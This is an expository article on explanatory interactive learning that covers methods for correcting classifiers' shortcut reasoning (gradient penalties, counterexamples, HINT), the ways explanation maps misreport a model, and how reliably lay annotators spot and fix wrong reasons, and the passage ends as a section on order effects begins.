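# Reliability of human feedback on model explanations in interactive learning

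## How a model learns from corrections to its explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, a person sees a machine-learning model's prediction with an explanation of it and corrects either one, and the model learns from the correction. Teso and Kersting (2018) introduced the framework under that name in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*. An earlier prototype, EluciDebug, sorted emails into work or personal, listed the words behind each decision, and let the user raise or lower each word's weight. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, count it as the first system to use explanations in interactive learning. Later work extends the idea to models whose weights people can't interpret directly, especially neural networks.

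Labels alone cannot reveal when a model gives the right answer for a reason that will stop working once the data change. Explanations are supposed to reveal this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) collects such cases, including medical classifiers that relied on hospital identifiers instead of signs of disease. A feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data, but not where the model will be used, is called a shortcut or, in many papers, a confounder. A model has a wrong reason when such a feature drives its prediction although it should not, even if the prediction is correct.

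The standard laboratory example is Decoy-MNIST, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made from the MNIST handwritten digits. They added a 4×4-pixel grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square is 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit, so a 0 has a white square (shade 255) and a 9 has a nearly black one (shade 30). In the test images, the shade is random. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 98% and 96% on the original digits. Testing the network on held-out training images would not have revealed the problem, because the shade matches the digit in those images too.

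A network can use the square instead of the digit because it receives only images and labels, and nothing in the task forbids it. Steinmann and colleagues add that training tends to settle on whatever is easiest to learn and on features with less noise. Handwriting varies from writer to writer, while every 3 in the training set has exactly the same shade of grey in its corner.

### One round of the loop

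The loop grew out of active learning, which aims to save labelling effort by selecting the examples a person labels. The model starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It selects the examples whose labels are expected to improve it most, often those it is least certain about, and a person labels them. The person sees only the example and gets no information about what the model has learned so far.

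Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divide the explanatory version into four steps called Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise. In a round on Decoy-MNIST, the system might select an image of a 7 from the pool, and the network might predict "7". An explanation method then produces a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. The map highlights the corner square but not the strokes of the digit. A person looks at the image, the prediction and the map, and marks the square as something the network should ignore. The system converts that mark into a form the network can train on, updates the network, and repeats the process with other images until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

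In practice, the person usually reviews a batch of images before the model changes. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the process as a debugging session followed by an update step.

Teso and Kersting distinguish three situations that the person may meet:

- The prediction and the explanation are both right. The person has nothing to do.
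- The prediction is wrong. The person supplies the correct label, as in ordinary active learning, and does not have to repair the explanation.
- The prediction is right and the explanation is wrong. The person marks the parts of the input that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.

Only the last situation is new, and it is the one that matters for Decoy-MNIST. An annotator who saw no saliency map would confirm the "7" and leave the shortcut uncorrected.

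Correcting a model's explanations can conflict somewhat with the way active learners choose their examples. A shortcut makes a model confident, so a system that asks only about uncertain cases may miss the images where the model relies on the shortcut. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies on photographs of people, selecting either uncertain images or images that the model classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. When the training set included five altered copies of each selected image, confident images led to saliency maps that overlapped much better with the person in the photograph (0.50 against 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1), but to lower accuracy (66% against 71%). Accuracy without any corrections was 75%.

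The several methods for computing a saliency map do not always agree. Input gradients measure how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network and gives a coarser heat map. LIME, the method that Teso and Kersting used, switches parts of the input on and off at random, records the predictions, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Because LIME samples at random, it can give different explanations for the same prediction. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts that came up most often.

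The choice of explanation method limits what a person can correct. For a representative Decoy-MNIST digit, Friedrich and colleagues found that the Grad-CAM map of an uncorrected network did not highlight the decoy square, although it was clear from the network's test accuracy that it was using the square. No annotator could have flagged the wrong reason from that map. Teso and Kersting also concede that explanations from the first rounds, when the model has seen little data, can be arbitrarily bad and may distract people. They suggest hiding these explanations at first.

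### Penalising the wrong reason

Once a person has marked the square, the system needs some way of acting on the mark. Ross and colleagues put it into the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$
L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \left(A_{nd}\, g_{nd}\right)^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^{2}, \qquad g_{nd} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}
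$$

Here *n* indexes the training examples, *k* the classes and *d* the input values of an example (for a digit, its 784 pixels), so $x_{nd}$ is the *d*-th input value of example *n*. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to that class. The network's weights are $\theta$. The mask *A* contains the person's correction, with $A_{nd} = 1$ if the person marked input *d* of example *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms.

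The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the last one keeps the weights small. Only the middle term is new. The derivative $g_{nd}$ measures how strongly the network's log-probabilities, summed over the classes, respond to a slight change in pixel *d*. The mask keeps this derivative only for the marked pixels, and the term sums the squares of the derivatives that remain. A network that uses the corner square to identify the digit has large derivatives there, which increase the loss. The easiest way to reduce this penalty is to make the network insensitive to the square's shade, which leaves only the strokes for identifying the digit.

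Ross and colleagues decided against training the network to have large gradients on the strokes, because gradients on relevant inputs should often be small when the network is confident, and because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. For the square, the target is known, since gradients there should be close to zero.

The usual way to choose the penalty strength $\lambda_1$ is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-back data, but this would favour a network that exploits the shortcut, because those data contain it too. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. If the penalty is far too strong, the network stops fitting the labels and its predictions become guesses.

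When masks covered all the squares, the network's test accuracy on Decoy-MNIST returned to the level seen with the original digits. Fewer masks were needed on a toy set of 5×5 colour images that two rules classify equally well. Masking about 1,000 examples (5% of the data) moved the network from one rule to the other, and 50 were enough when every training batch included the masked examples.

The penalty's main technical weakness is that the gradient is a local measurement. A derivative of zero at shade 180 does not guarantee that the network ignores a jump from 180 to 80. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, point out that in deep networks a tiny change to the irrelevant pixels can alter the gradient drastically. They therefore penalise the largest gradient within a set distance of the training image, changing only the masked pixels. Computing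 that maximum exactly is intractable, so they approximate it, and they report accuracy about 6 percentage points higher on average than with earlier methods.

A related problem is that training can correct the type of explanation map it optimises more than it corrects other types. In the 2022 comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, the loss penalised input-gradient maps, and the penalty reduced the highlighted share of the decoy square in those maps from 23% to zero. In LIME maps of the same networks, the share fell only from 60% to 32%.

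### Adding examples in which the shortcut fails

CAIPI, the algorithm that Teso and Kersting proposed, leaves the loss alone and changes the data. Its explanations come from LIME, so each part *j* of the input has a weight $w_j$, and the correction is the set

$$
C = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \text{ and the user believes part } j \text{ to be irrelevant} \,\}.
$$

For every part in *C*, the algorithm makes *c* copies of the example. In each copy, it replaces that part with random values, an alternative value, or the value of the same part in another training example of the same class, and leaves the label unchanged. It then adds these counterexamples to the training set and retrains the model.

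The 7 with the telltale square yields several more 7s with the same strokes and a random shade in the corner. Among these copies, the strokes still indicate the digit but the shade does not. Teso and Kersting explain the effect geometrically for a linear classifier with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. The copies differ only in the irrelevant feature and must all be on the same side of the boundary. Giving that feature any weight moves some copies towards the wrong side, so the fit improves as the weight approaches zero.

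They tested this on a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with the same corner squares. Without corrections, a network scored 48% on the test images. Adding one counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and adding more raised it above the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty. The first gain is striking because the original images remained in the training set, so half of all the images still had a square that matched the label.

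CAIPI works with any model and any kind of saliency map because it doesn't need gradients or access to the network's interior. However, it requires more storage and human effort. Friedrich and colleagues found that the gradient penalty could overcome the decoy squares with a few dozen corrections, while counterexamples took considerably more.

### Rewarding the right reason

HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) starts from what the model should use, whereas the two previous methods start from what it should not. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Taking a HINT* for systems that answer questions about pictures. Such systems often answer from the wording of the question alone. For example, when asked what colour the bananas are, they answer "yellow" whether or not the bananas are ripe.

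The human input consisted of attention maps from an earlier experiment, in which people saw a question with a blurred picture and sharpened one region after another until they could answer. These maps are rationales, meaning the regions (or, in a text, the words) that a person marks as the reason for a label. They covered about 6% of the training data. HINT gives each region of a picture two scores. One measures how much of the human attention falls inside the region rather than outside it. The other, written $\alpha$, is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the features of the region. The two scales are not comparable, so HINT compares only the rankings:

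$$
L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',\,r)\in S} \left|\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}\right| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}
$$

The set *S* contains every pair of regions for which the people ranked *r* above *r′* but the network ranks *r′* above *r*. Each such pair adds the size of the disagreement to the loss. $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for answering questions, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

On a test set whose common answers differ from those in training, HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried training the network's built-in attention weights to match the human maps, but this didn't improve accuracy (39.4%). They think this is because later layers don't have to use the regions that the attention selects. Even with HINT, the network's importance scores agreed only modestly with the human ones. On new pictures, the rank correlation between the two rose from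 −0.09 to 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

HINT as published involves no interaction. The people who made the maps never saw an explanation from the model, so they demonstrated a reason and did not correct one. Friedrich and colleagues fitted it into the loop by comparing the model's saliency map with a mask of the relevant pixels, and then ran all three approaches on the decoy data with a small convolutional network:

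| Training | Test accuracy, Decoy-MNIST | Test accuracy, decoy Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Same images without the squares | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| Squares, no corrections | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Counterexamples (Teso and Kersting) | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| Reward (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% |

The reward for responding to the garment failed completely on the clothing images. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that it was not enough to overcome the shortcut. This is plausible, because a network can respond to the garment and still respond to the grey square. A penalty blocks one wrong reason, but the network can still rely on another. On photographs of skin lesions, a network penalised for using coloured patches beside the lesion relied on the dark corners of the picture, which nobody had marked. Friedrich and colleagues also argue that people can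 usually name a wrong reason more easily than the right one. Marking a grey square, for example, takes far less work than outlining everything that makes a shirt recognisable.

Tests with decoy squares somewhat overstate how well all of these methods work, because a square is small and easy to cut out. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, used three kinds of shortcut: a coloured patch, a background that tends to go with the class, and a colour cast over the whole image. Every image came with an exact mask of the object. Constraining the saliency maps made them match the masks better, by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on data without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on images with everything but the object removed, a method related to CAIPI's counterexamples, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It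 worked best on the patch and on strong background shortcuts, and less well on the colour cast, which no mask can separate from the object. These figures are fairly optimistic, since for each method the team kept the setting that scored highest on the shortcut-free test. A better-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence of a better model, even when the corrections contain no mistakes.

### Where the corrections came from

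Almost none of these experiments used corrections from human annotators. Ross and colleagues had placed the squares themselves, so they filled in the mask from the known positions. Apart from a questionnaire about trust, Teso and Kersting worked with simulated users, whose corrections they assumed to be "correct and complete", meaning that the simulated annotator finds every irrelevant part that the explanation highlights and never marks a relevant one. In their experiment with newsgroup posts, a feature-selection algorithm chose the words that counted as relevant. They grant in a footnote that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts, and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight.

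Later studies have often continued to simulate human feedback. In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues observed that earlier research had tested only correct feedback, and they added a benchmark with faulty corrections, which were also simulated. Most experiments in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) use an "oracle teacher", a second network trained on data without the shortcut, while a few use a human teacher. Ghitu and colleagues wrote in the same year that work on these methods largely overlooks the quality of annotations. In 2026, Satriani and colleagues simulated user feedback with outlines of the person in each photograph. Because those outlines include clothes, the feedback could not correct a model for inferring gender from clothing, one of the stereotypes the study set out to address.

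If the assumption fails and an annotator overlooks the square, the corresponding row of *A* is all zeros, the penalty for that image vanishes, and the network keeps the shortcut unless other corrections remove it. If the annotator mistakenly marks the strokes of the 7 as irrelevant, the gradient penalty trains the network to ignore the digit. CAIPI's effect is arguably worse, because it produces copies still labelled "7" in which the strokes are scrambled and the grey square is the only intact clue. Under HINT, an annotator who marks the square as important trains the network to use it.

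Nothing else in the training data would expose such an error, because only the correction distinguishes the square from the strokes. Both predict the label equally well in that data, which is why the network learned the wrong feature and why accuracy on held-back images could not guide the choice of $\lambda_1$. Teso and Kersting propose giving doubtful corrections less weight, but this requires a rough idea of how often people's corrections are wrong.

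## What counts as a wrong reason and as a reliable correction

To estimate how often people's corrections are wrong, researchers need a rule for deciding which ones are wrong. The rule is obvious for Decoy-MNIST, where the shortcut is a grey square that has nothing to do with handwriting. In most real data, nobody added the shortcut deliberately, and people can disagree about whether a model should use a feature.

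Machine-learning researchers disagree about what counts as a wrong reason. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 287 papers use the term "spurious correlation". In 44% of them the objection is that the correlation fails on new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it causes harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Some papers give more than one of these reasons. Only 12 papers use the standard statistical definition, a correlation that is not causal.

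The criteria often agree. One pneumonia classifier relied on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different spot at each hospital, and the token is a wrong reason by every criterion. The criteria can disagree when the model is a filter for abusive comments. Minority groups attract a lot of abuse online, so a mention of such a group is a real and stable predictor of abuse, but a filter that relies on it will also block harmless posts that mention the group. Telling the filter to ignore the word "gay" is right if the aim is to avoid harm, and arguably wrong if the only aim is to predict well.

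Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable data set. Even a test on new data therefore requires a person to decide which data matter.

### Four standards for a correction

A correction can meet or fail four separate standards:

- It is true of the task. The model really should ignore the marked feature (or use it, if that is what the correction asks for).
- It is true of the model. The prediction really depends on the feature that the person wants removed, or really neglects the one the person wants used.
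- Other competent people would give the same correction.
- It improves the model's predictions where the model will be used.

Each of these can hold when the other three fail. Suppose a classifier labels product reviews positive or negative and highlights the words behind each decision. Annotators mark words it should ignore, and the system adds copies of the review with those words replaced to the training data, as CAIPI does.

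An annotator marks the word "verified" in a shop's reviews as a wrong reason because she knows the shop's software inserts it. Her colleagues would leave it alone because they think the customers wrote it. The explanation highlights the word, but the classifier gives it no weight, so her correction changes nothing. The correction is true of the task but meets no other standard of reliability.

Another annotator misclicks and marks "terrible" as a wrong reason in a negative review. The correction identifies a word the classifier does rely on, but that word is excellent evidence of a negative review, and the classifier gets worse without it.

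Most annotators might mark "problems" as a wrong reason for classifying a review as positive, because it looks like a negative word. They would agree with each other and still be wrong about the task, since "problems" predicts positive reviews. If the explanation highlights the word even though the classifier doesn't use it, they are also wrong about the model, and the correction doesn't help.

Finally, a person mistakenly marks "sturdy", a useful word that the classifier has not yet learned to use. The extra copies happen to make the training data more varied, so accuracy rises a little even though the correction was wrong in every respect.

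In a study of real chest X-rays, marks that were correct for the task did not reliably help. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, used images in which boxes mark the signs of pneumonia. They selected the training images so that 90% of the sick patients had X-rays taken from the same direction, and reversed this in the test images. They scored networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

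A network trained without the boxes scored 0.20. Applying the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues outside the boxes barely changed the score (0.21). A related penalty, GradMask, produced the saliency maps that best matched the boxes, but the network did no better than guessing (0.49). The best score, 0.68, came from training the network to form the same internal representation whether or not the area outside the boxes was scrambled, though its saliency maps matched the boxes no better than before. When the direction of the X-ray had no link with the disease, this method lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.60. Accurate boxes therefore helped, had no effect or did harm depending on the training method and on whether there was a shortcut to remove.

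This is a reason not to judge people's corrections by their effect on accuracy. Corrections are collected to improve the model, but whether it improves depends on much that the annotator does not control. By the definition of a wrong reason, a justified correction has to be right about both the task and the model. Agreement between annotators is useful evidence about the task, but the "problems" example shows how a whole group can be wrong.

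### Odd-looking features that predict well

The "problems" example comes from an experiment in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024). The researchers trained five classifiers, each on Amazon reviews from a different product category, and looked for words that predict the opposite of the sentiment they seem to express. "Problems" predicts a positive review because customers write "no more problems" when they are happy. "Fit" predicts a negative review of a car part because people rarely praise a part for fitting but do complain when it doesn't. The classifiers performed well on new reviews, and the researchers only tested words whose removal made performance significantly worse, so these words are not accidents of the training data.

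They recruited 300 people online and gave each of them four such words. Participants judged whether each word pointed to a positive or a negative review, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Without any help, they got the direction right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They both got the direction right and accepted the word as evidence in only 25% of cases. So even when they got the direction right, about half the time they rejected a reason that the classifier needed. An annotator who acted on this intuition would correctly see that the model relies on the word but wrongly mark it as a bad reason.

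The 25% figure is weak evidence of how often people reject sound reasons in general, because Qu and colleagues chose words that looked odd and showed them outside any review. Their other results suggest that the participants mostly lacked information. A pie chart of how often the word occurred in positive and negative training reviews significantly improved both judgements. It did not make people better at describing situations in which the word would carry that sentiment, so they may have accepted the word without understanding why it works. Adding example reviews or typical phrases to the chart gave the best results overall. Participants' confidence stayed near the middle of the scale in every group, even those that did much better.

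The word "minutes" is an even harder case. It predicts positive reviews of car products ("5 minutes to install") and negative reviews of pet products ("broke within minutes"). It is a sound reason in a classifier for car products, but a shortcut if the shop starts using the same classifier for pet products. An annotator can't tell which it is without knowing where the model will be used.

A feature can also be necessary while carrying no information about the answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to work out whether a reading is high for that patient. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. In its simplest form, the model has to predict *Y* from two inputs, where

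$$
X_1 = Y - X_2
$$

and $X_2$ is independent of *Y*. The best model adds the two inputs, which gives *Y* exactly.

For example, let *Y* be 1 or −1 and let $X_2$ be −2, 0 or 2, with all combinations equally likely. An expert sees $X_2$ highlighted, knows it is unrelated to the answer, and marks it as irrelevant. The model now has only $X_1$. The values 3 and −3 still determine the answer, but 1 and −1 occur equally often with either answer and make up two thirds of the cases, so accuracy drops from 100% to 67%.

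The expert was right that $X_2$ alone carries no information about *Y*, but the correction was still wrong because the model should keep using $X_2$. This is a serious problem for explanatory interactive learning, since Haufe and colleagues show that input gradients, LIME and several other popular methods assign importance to suppressors. Asking annotators whether a feature is related to the answer can therefore lead to wrong corrections. Annotators need to judge whether the model would do better without the feature, which a domain expert may be unable to tell from a highlighted input.

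### The right region, used in the wrong way

A model can also have a wrong reason, such as a digit's colour, that no mark on a saliency map could express. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in the training images, but colour no longer matches the digit in the test images. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) reports that a simple network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 23% on the test images. When given a 0 in the colour of the training 9s, the network predicted 9, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted the 0.

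An annotator in the loop would see training images, where the predictions are correct and the maps cover the digit, and would reasonably report no fault. The annotator would be right that the region is relevant but would miss that the model is using the digit's colour, which is the wrong reason. Marking the digit as irrelevant would not solve this, because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels.

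Stammer and colleagues changed the explanation instead. Their second example uses scenes of geometric objects, where the correct rule is that the scene contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but all the large cubes in the training scenes are grey. A saliency map correctly highlights the cube but doesn't show whether the model used its size or its colour. Their system first describes each object by its shape, size, material and colour, and then shows which of these properties led to the decision. A person can then tell it to ignore colour, for one image or for all of them. The same annotator might miss every wrong reason with one kind of explanation and catch most of them with another, so a figure for how well people spot wrong reasons applies only to the kind of explanation tested.

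### Maps that misreport the model

The maps discussed so far have been accurate, if sometimes too coarse. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it identifies all the parts of the input that substantially influence the output and no others (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026). Looking at a map is not enough to establish that it is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a faithful explanation reports what the model does, which may differ from what a human would do with the same input. Teso and colleagues list soundness and completeness among the principles for explanations that people are supposed to correct.

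Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured how badly maps can fail here. They trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag in hand X-rays and others to do without it. To check that this had worked, they added the tag to untagged images, which switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time in the networks that relied on the tag and less than 10% of the time in the others. They then gave both kinds of network tagged images and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their similarity scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and two unrelated images score well below 0.1.

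With input gradients, the maps scored 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for networks that did not. On a task with dog breeds, the order was reversed (0.71 and 0.76). A person looking at these maps would have little chance of telling which network had the fault.

Viviano and colleagues found something similar in a toy task about counting crosses. They trained one network on images in which they had scrambled the telltale box, so it could not learn the shortcut. The network did well on the test images, but its maps still highlighted the box. The researchers suspect that filters learned from the relevant part of an image also respond to similar shapes elsewhere. The network may therefore respond slightly to the box without its answers depending on it.

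These errors are unlikely to be random. *Feature salience* (2026) finds that explanation methods mostly highlight whatever stands out visually, and Haufe and colleagues add that this happened even with features absent from the training data. Tags and coloured patches stand out, and annotators also expect such features to be shortcuts. The map and the annotator's suspicion can therefore support each other when both are wrong about the model.

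A compact map is no safer a basis for correction than a broad one. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared compact maps of the fingers from one method with another method's broad maps of the whole hand and some of its surroundings. It found the compact maps less faithful. When the input contained only the region they highlighted, the network's confidence fell by 97% on average. An annotator who marked the surroundings on the broad map as irrelevant could have been removing something the network needed.

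Maps can also leave out a real fault. Adebayo and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested reliably revealed a network's dependence on a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some methods may expose shortcuts that the user does not already know about. Such methods would help people find more faults, but would not stop them from correcting faults that don't exist.

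When a careful person marks a tag that the model ignores, the correction is true of the task and most colleagues would agree with it. It probably doesn't harm the model, but it wastes effort and may leave the person believing they have fixed something. Marking a suppressor just as carefully does damage the model.

### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers are needed to describe how well someone separates wrong reasons from sound ones. The hit rate is the share of wrong reasons that the person flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound reasons that the person flags by mistake:

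$$
H = \frac{\text{wrong reasons flagged}}{\text{all wrong reasons}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{sound reasons flagged}}{\text{all sound reasons}}
$$

A person can get a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing, but either strategy makes the other rate as bad as possible and gives the model no information.

The two rates come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as noticing a faint tone. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI systems for errors. They separate sensitivity, or how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, or how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is

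$$
d' = z(H) - z(F),
$$

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who flags 70% of the wrong reasons and 20% of the sound ones has a *d′* of about 1.4. Someone who flags 39% and 5% has the same *d′*, and is simply more reluctant to flag. Someone who flags 70% of both has a *d′* of zero, although the hit rate looks respectable.

Published figures need careful reading because the same term can refer to different things. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, defines a hit as accepting correct advice from an AI system and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice.

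Even with both rates, one cannot say how many of a person's corrections are justified without knowing how common wrong reasons are. Suppose a model gives 1,000 explanations, of which 50 show a wrong reason. A user flags 70% of those, which is 35, and 20% of the 950 sound ones, which is 190. That makes 225 corrections, and only 35 of them (about 16%) are justified. In general, if *p* is the share of wrong reasons, the justified share is

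$$
\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}.
$$

The same user, with the same two rates, does very differently as *p* changes:

| Wrong reasons per 1,000 | Justified corrections | Mistaken corrections | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 198 | 3% |
| 50 | 35 | 190 | 16% |
| 100 | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| 200 | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| 500 | 350 | 100 | 78% |
| 900 | 630 | 20 | 97% |

Benchmarks like Decoy-MNIST belong near the bottom of the table because every training image contains the square and the uncorrected network relies on it heavily. A user who does well on them could still make mostly mistaken corrections to a model that is only occasionally at fault. Within a single project, if the early corrections work, wrong reasons become rarer, and a user who keeps flagging right and wrong reasons at the same rates will make a growing share of mistaken corrections.

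When wrong reasons are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching every fault. If 50 of every 1,000 reasons are wrong, raising the user's hit rate from 70% to 100% increases the share of corrections that are justified only from 16% to 21%. Keeping the hit rate at 70% but cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% increases that share to 42%. A user who flags more reluctantly, but is no better at telling wrong reasons from right ones, would have a hit rate of 39% at the same 5% false-alarm rate. The justified share would then be 29%, but the user would miss 61% of the wrong reasons. Whether more reluctant flagging is better depends on how much damage a mistaken correction does compared with a missed fault.

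Some false alarms come from errors in the explanation maps, not from the user. Suppose a user reads every map perfectly, and the maps show all 50 real faults but also show a nonexistent fault in 10% of the 950 sound cases. The user then makes 145 corrections, 95 of them mistaken. Every correction matches what the map shows, but only about a third address a real fault in the model. An experiment that uses artificial maps with planted errors measures how accurately people read the maps, whereas a model learning from real maps also receives the mistaken corrections that the maps cause.

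## How well lay users spot and correct wrong reasons

Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments with planted errors, in which 713 people recruited online corrected an image classifier's supposed explanations. The instructions described a classifier that had learned to find human faces in blurred photographs, but no such classifier existed. Each photograph came with a box marking the region that had supposedly led to the classifier's decision. Every photograph contained exactly one face, and a correct box surrounded only that face.

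Participants had six seconds per photograph. If they thought the box was in exactly the right place, they pressed a button to confirm it. Otherwise they clicked where it belonged, as often as they liked until time ran out. They could move the box but not resize it. The 359 people in the first experiment judged 40 photographs, and the 354 in the second judged 40 before and 40 after a fictitious model update.

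In the first experiment, 24 of the 40 boxes were right, 8 covered a quarter of the correct area, and 8 missed it completely. Half of the photographs were easy and half were difficult, based on how well people did on them in a small pilot study.

### Better than confirming everything, but not always

The experiments score each answer by how much two boxes overlap. All the boxes in a photograph have the same size, so

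$$
\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{area}(B_{\text{face}} \cap B_{\text{user}})}{\text{area}(B_{\text{face}})}, \qquad
\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{area}(B_{\text{model}} \cap B_{\text{user}})}{\text{area}(B_{\text{model}})},
$$

where $B_{\text{face}}$ is the correct box, $B_{\text{model}}$ the one on display, and $B_{\text{user}}$ the participant's final answer. Accuracy is 1 if the participant's box coincides with the correct one and 0 if it misses it entirely. When the displayed box is right, accuracy and agreement are the same number.

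Pesenti and colleagues describe the feedback as generally satisfactory. A useful comparison is a user who confirms every box without looking, whose score is determined by the proportion of right and wrong boxes. The figures for the second experiment come from the session after the update, when everyone saw the same photographs.

| Accuracy | Participants, experiment 1 | Confirming everything, experiment 1 | Participants, experiment 2 | Confirming everything, experiment 2 |
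|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Easy photographs | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Difficult photographs | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Displayed box right | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Displayed box wrong | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

Participants did far better than the lazy user on easy photographs. On difficult ones, they did slightly worse in both experiments because moving correct boxes cancelled out their gains from fixing wrong ones.

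Here too, the value of the feedback depends on how common wrong explanations are. If *p* is the share of wrong boxes, the first experiment's participants changed the average overlap by

$$
p\,(0.69 - 0.125) - (1-p)\,(1 - 0.80),
$$

which is positive only if *p* is above about 26%. The second experiment gives 24%. In both, 40% of the boxes were wrong. With a model whose explanations are wrong one time in ten, the same people making the same kinds of error would have left the boxes worse than they found them. They might of course become more reluctant to move boxes if they rarely saw a wrong one.

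Agreement with the wrong boxes rose from 0.18 in the first experiment to 0.31 in the second, but about half of that rise came from a change in the boxes, not from people accepting more errors. Some wrong boxes partly covered the face, so even someone who corrected every box perfectly would score above zero. In the first experiment, half of the wrong boxes had an overlap of 0.25 with the correct one, so perfect corrections would give an average agreement of 0.125. For the second, Pesenti and colleagues shifted four of the boxes that had missed the face so that they partly covered it. As a result, 12 of the 16 wrong boxes partly covered the face, and the average agreement for perfect corrections rose to about 0.19.

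These averages also imply minimum hit and false-alarm rates, if moving a box counts as flagging it. Confirming a box gives an agreement of 1. If participants in the first experiment had confirmed more than 18% of the wrong boxes, their average agreement would have been above 0.18, so their hit rate was at least 82%. In the second experiment it was at least 69%. Likewise, participants moved at least 20% of the right boxes in the first experiment and 16% in the second. The real false-alarm rates were probably much higher, because a box moved slightly still covers part of the face. If the moved boxes still overlapped the correct position by half, participants in the first experiment moved 40% of the right ones.

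People's eagerness to move the boxes came partly from the instructions, which told them to move a box if it could be better placed "even slightly". Many of the false alarms may have been nudges of a few pixels, which would do a model little harm. Noticing a fault was easier than repairing it. People moved at least 82% of the wrong boxes, but their final boxes covered only 69% of the correct area on average. People only have to notice the fault for a method that penalizes the wrong region, but they also have to correct it for a method like HINT, which rewards the right region.

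### Whether first impressions distort the corrections

An interactive learner presents its predictions one after another, so the faults users see early might affect how they judge everything that follows, which psychologists call an order effect. If feedback improves the learner's explanations, users would routinely see the worst ones first.

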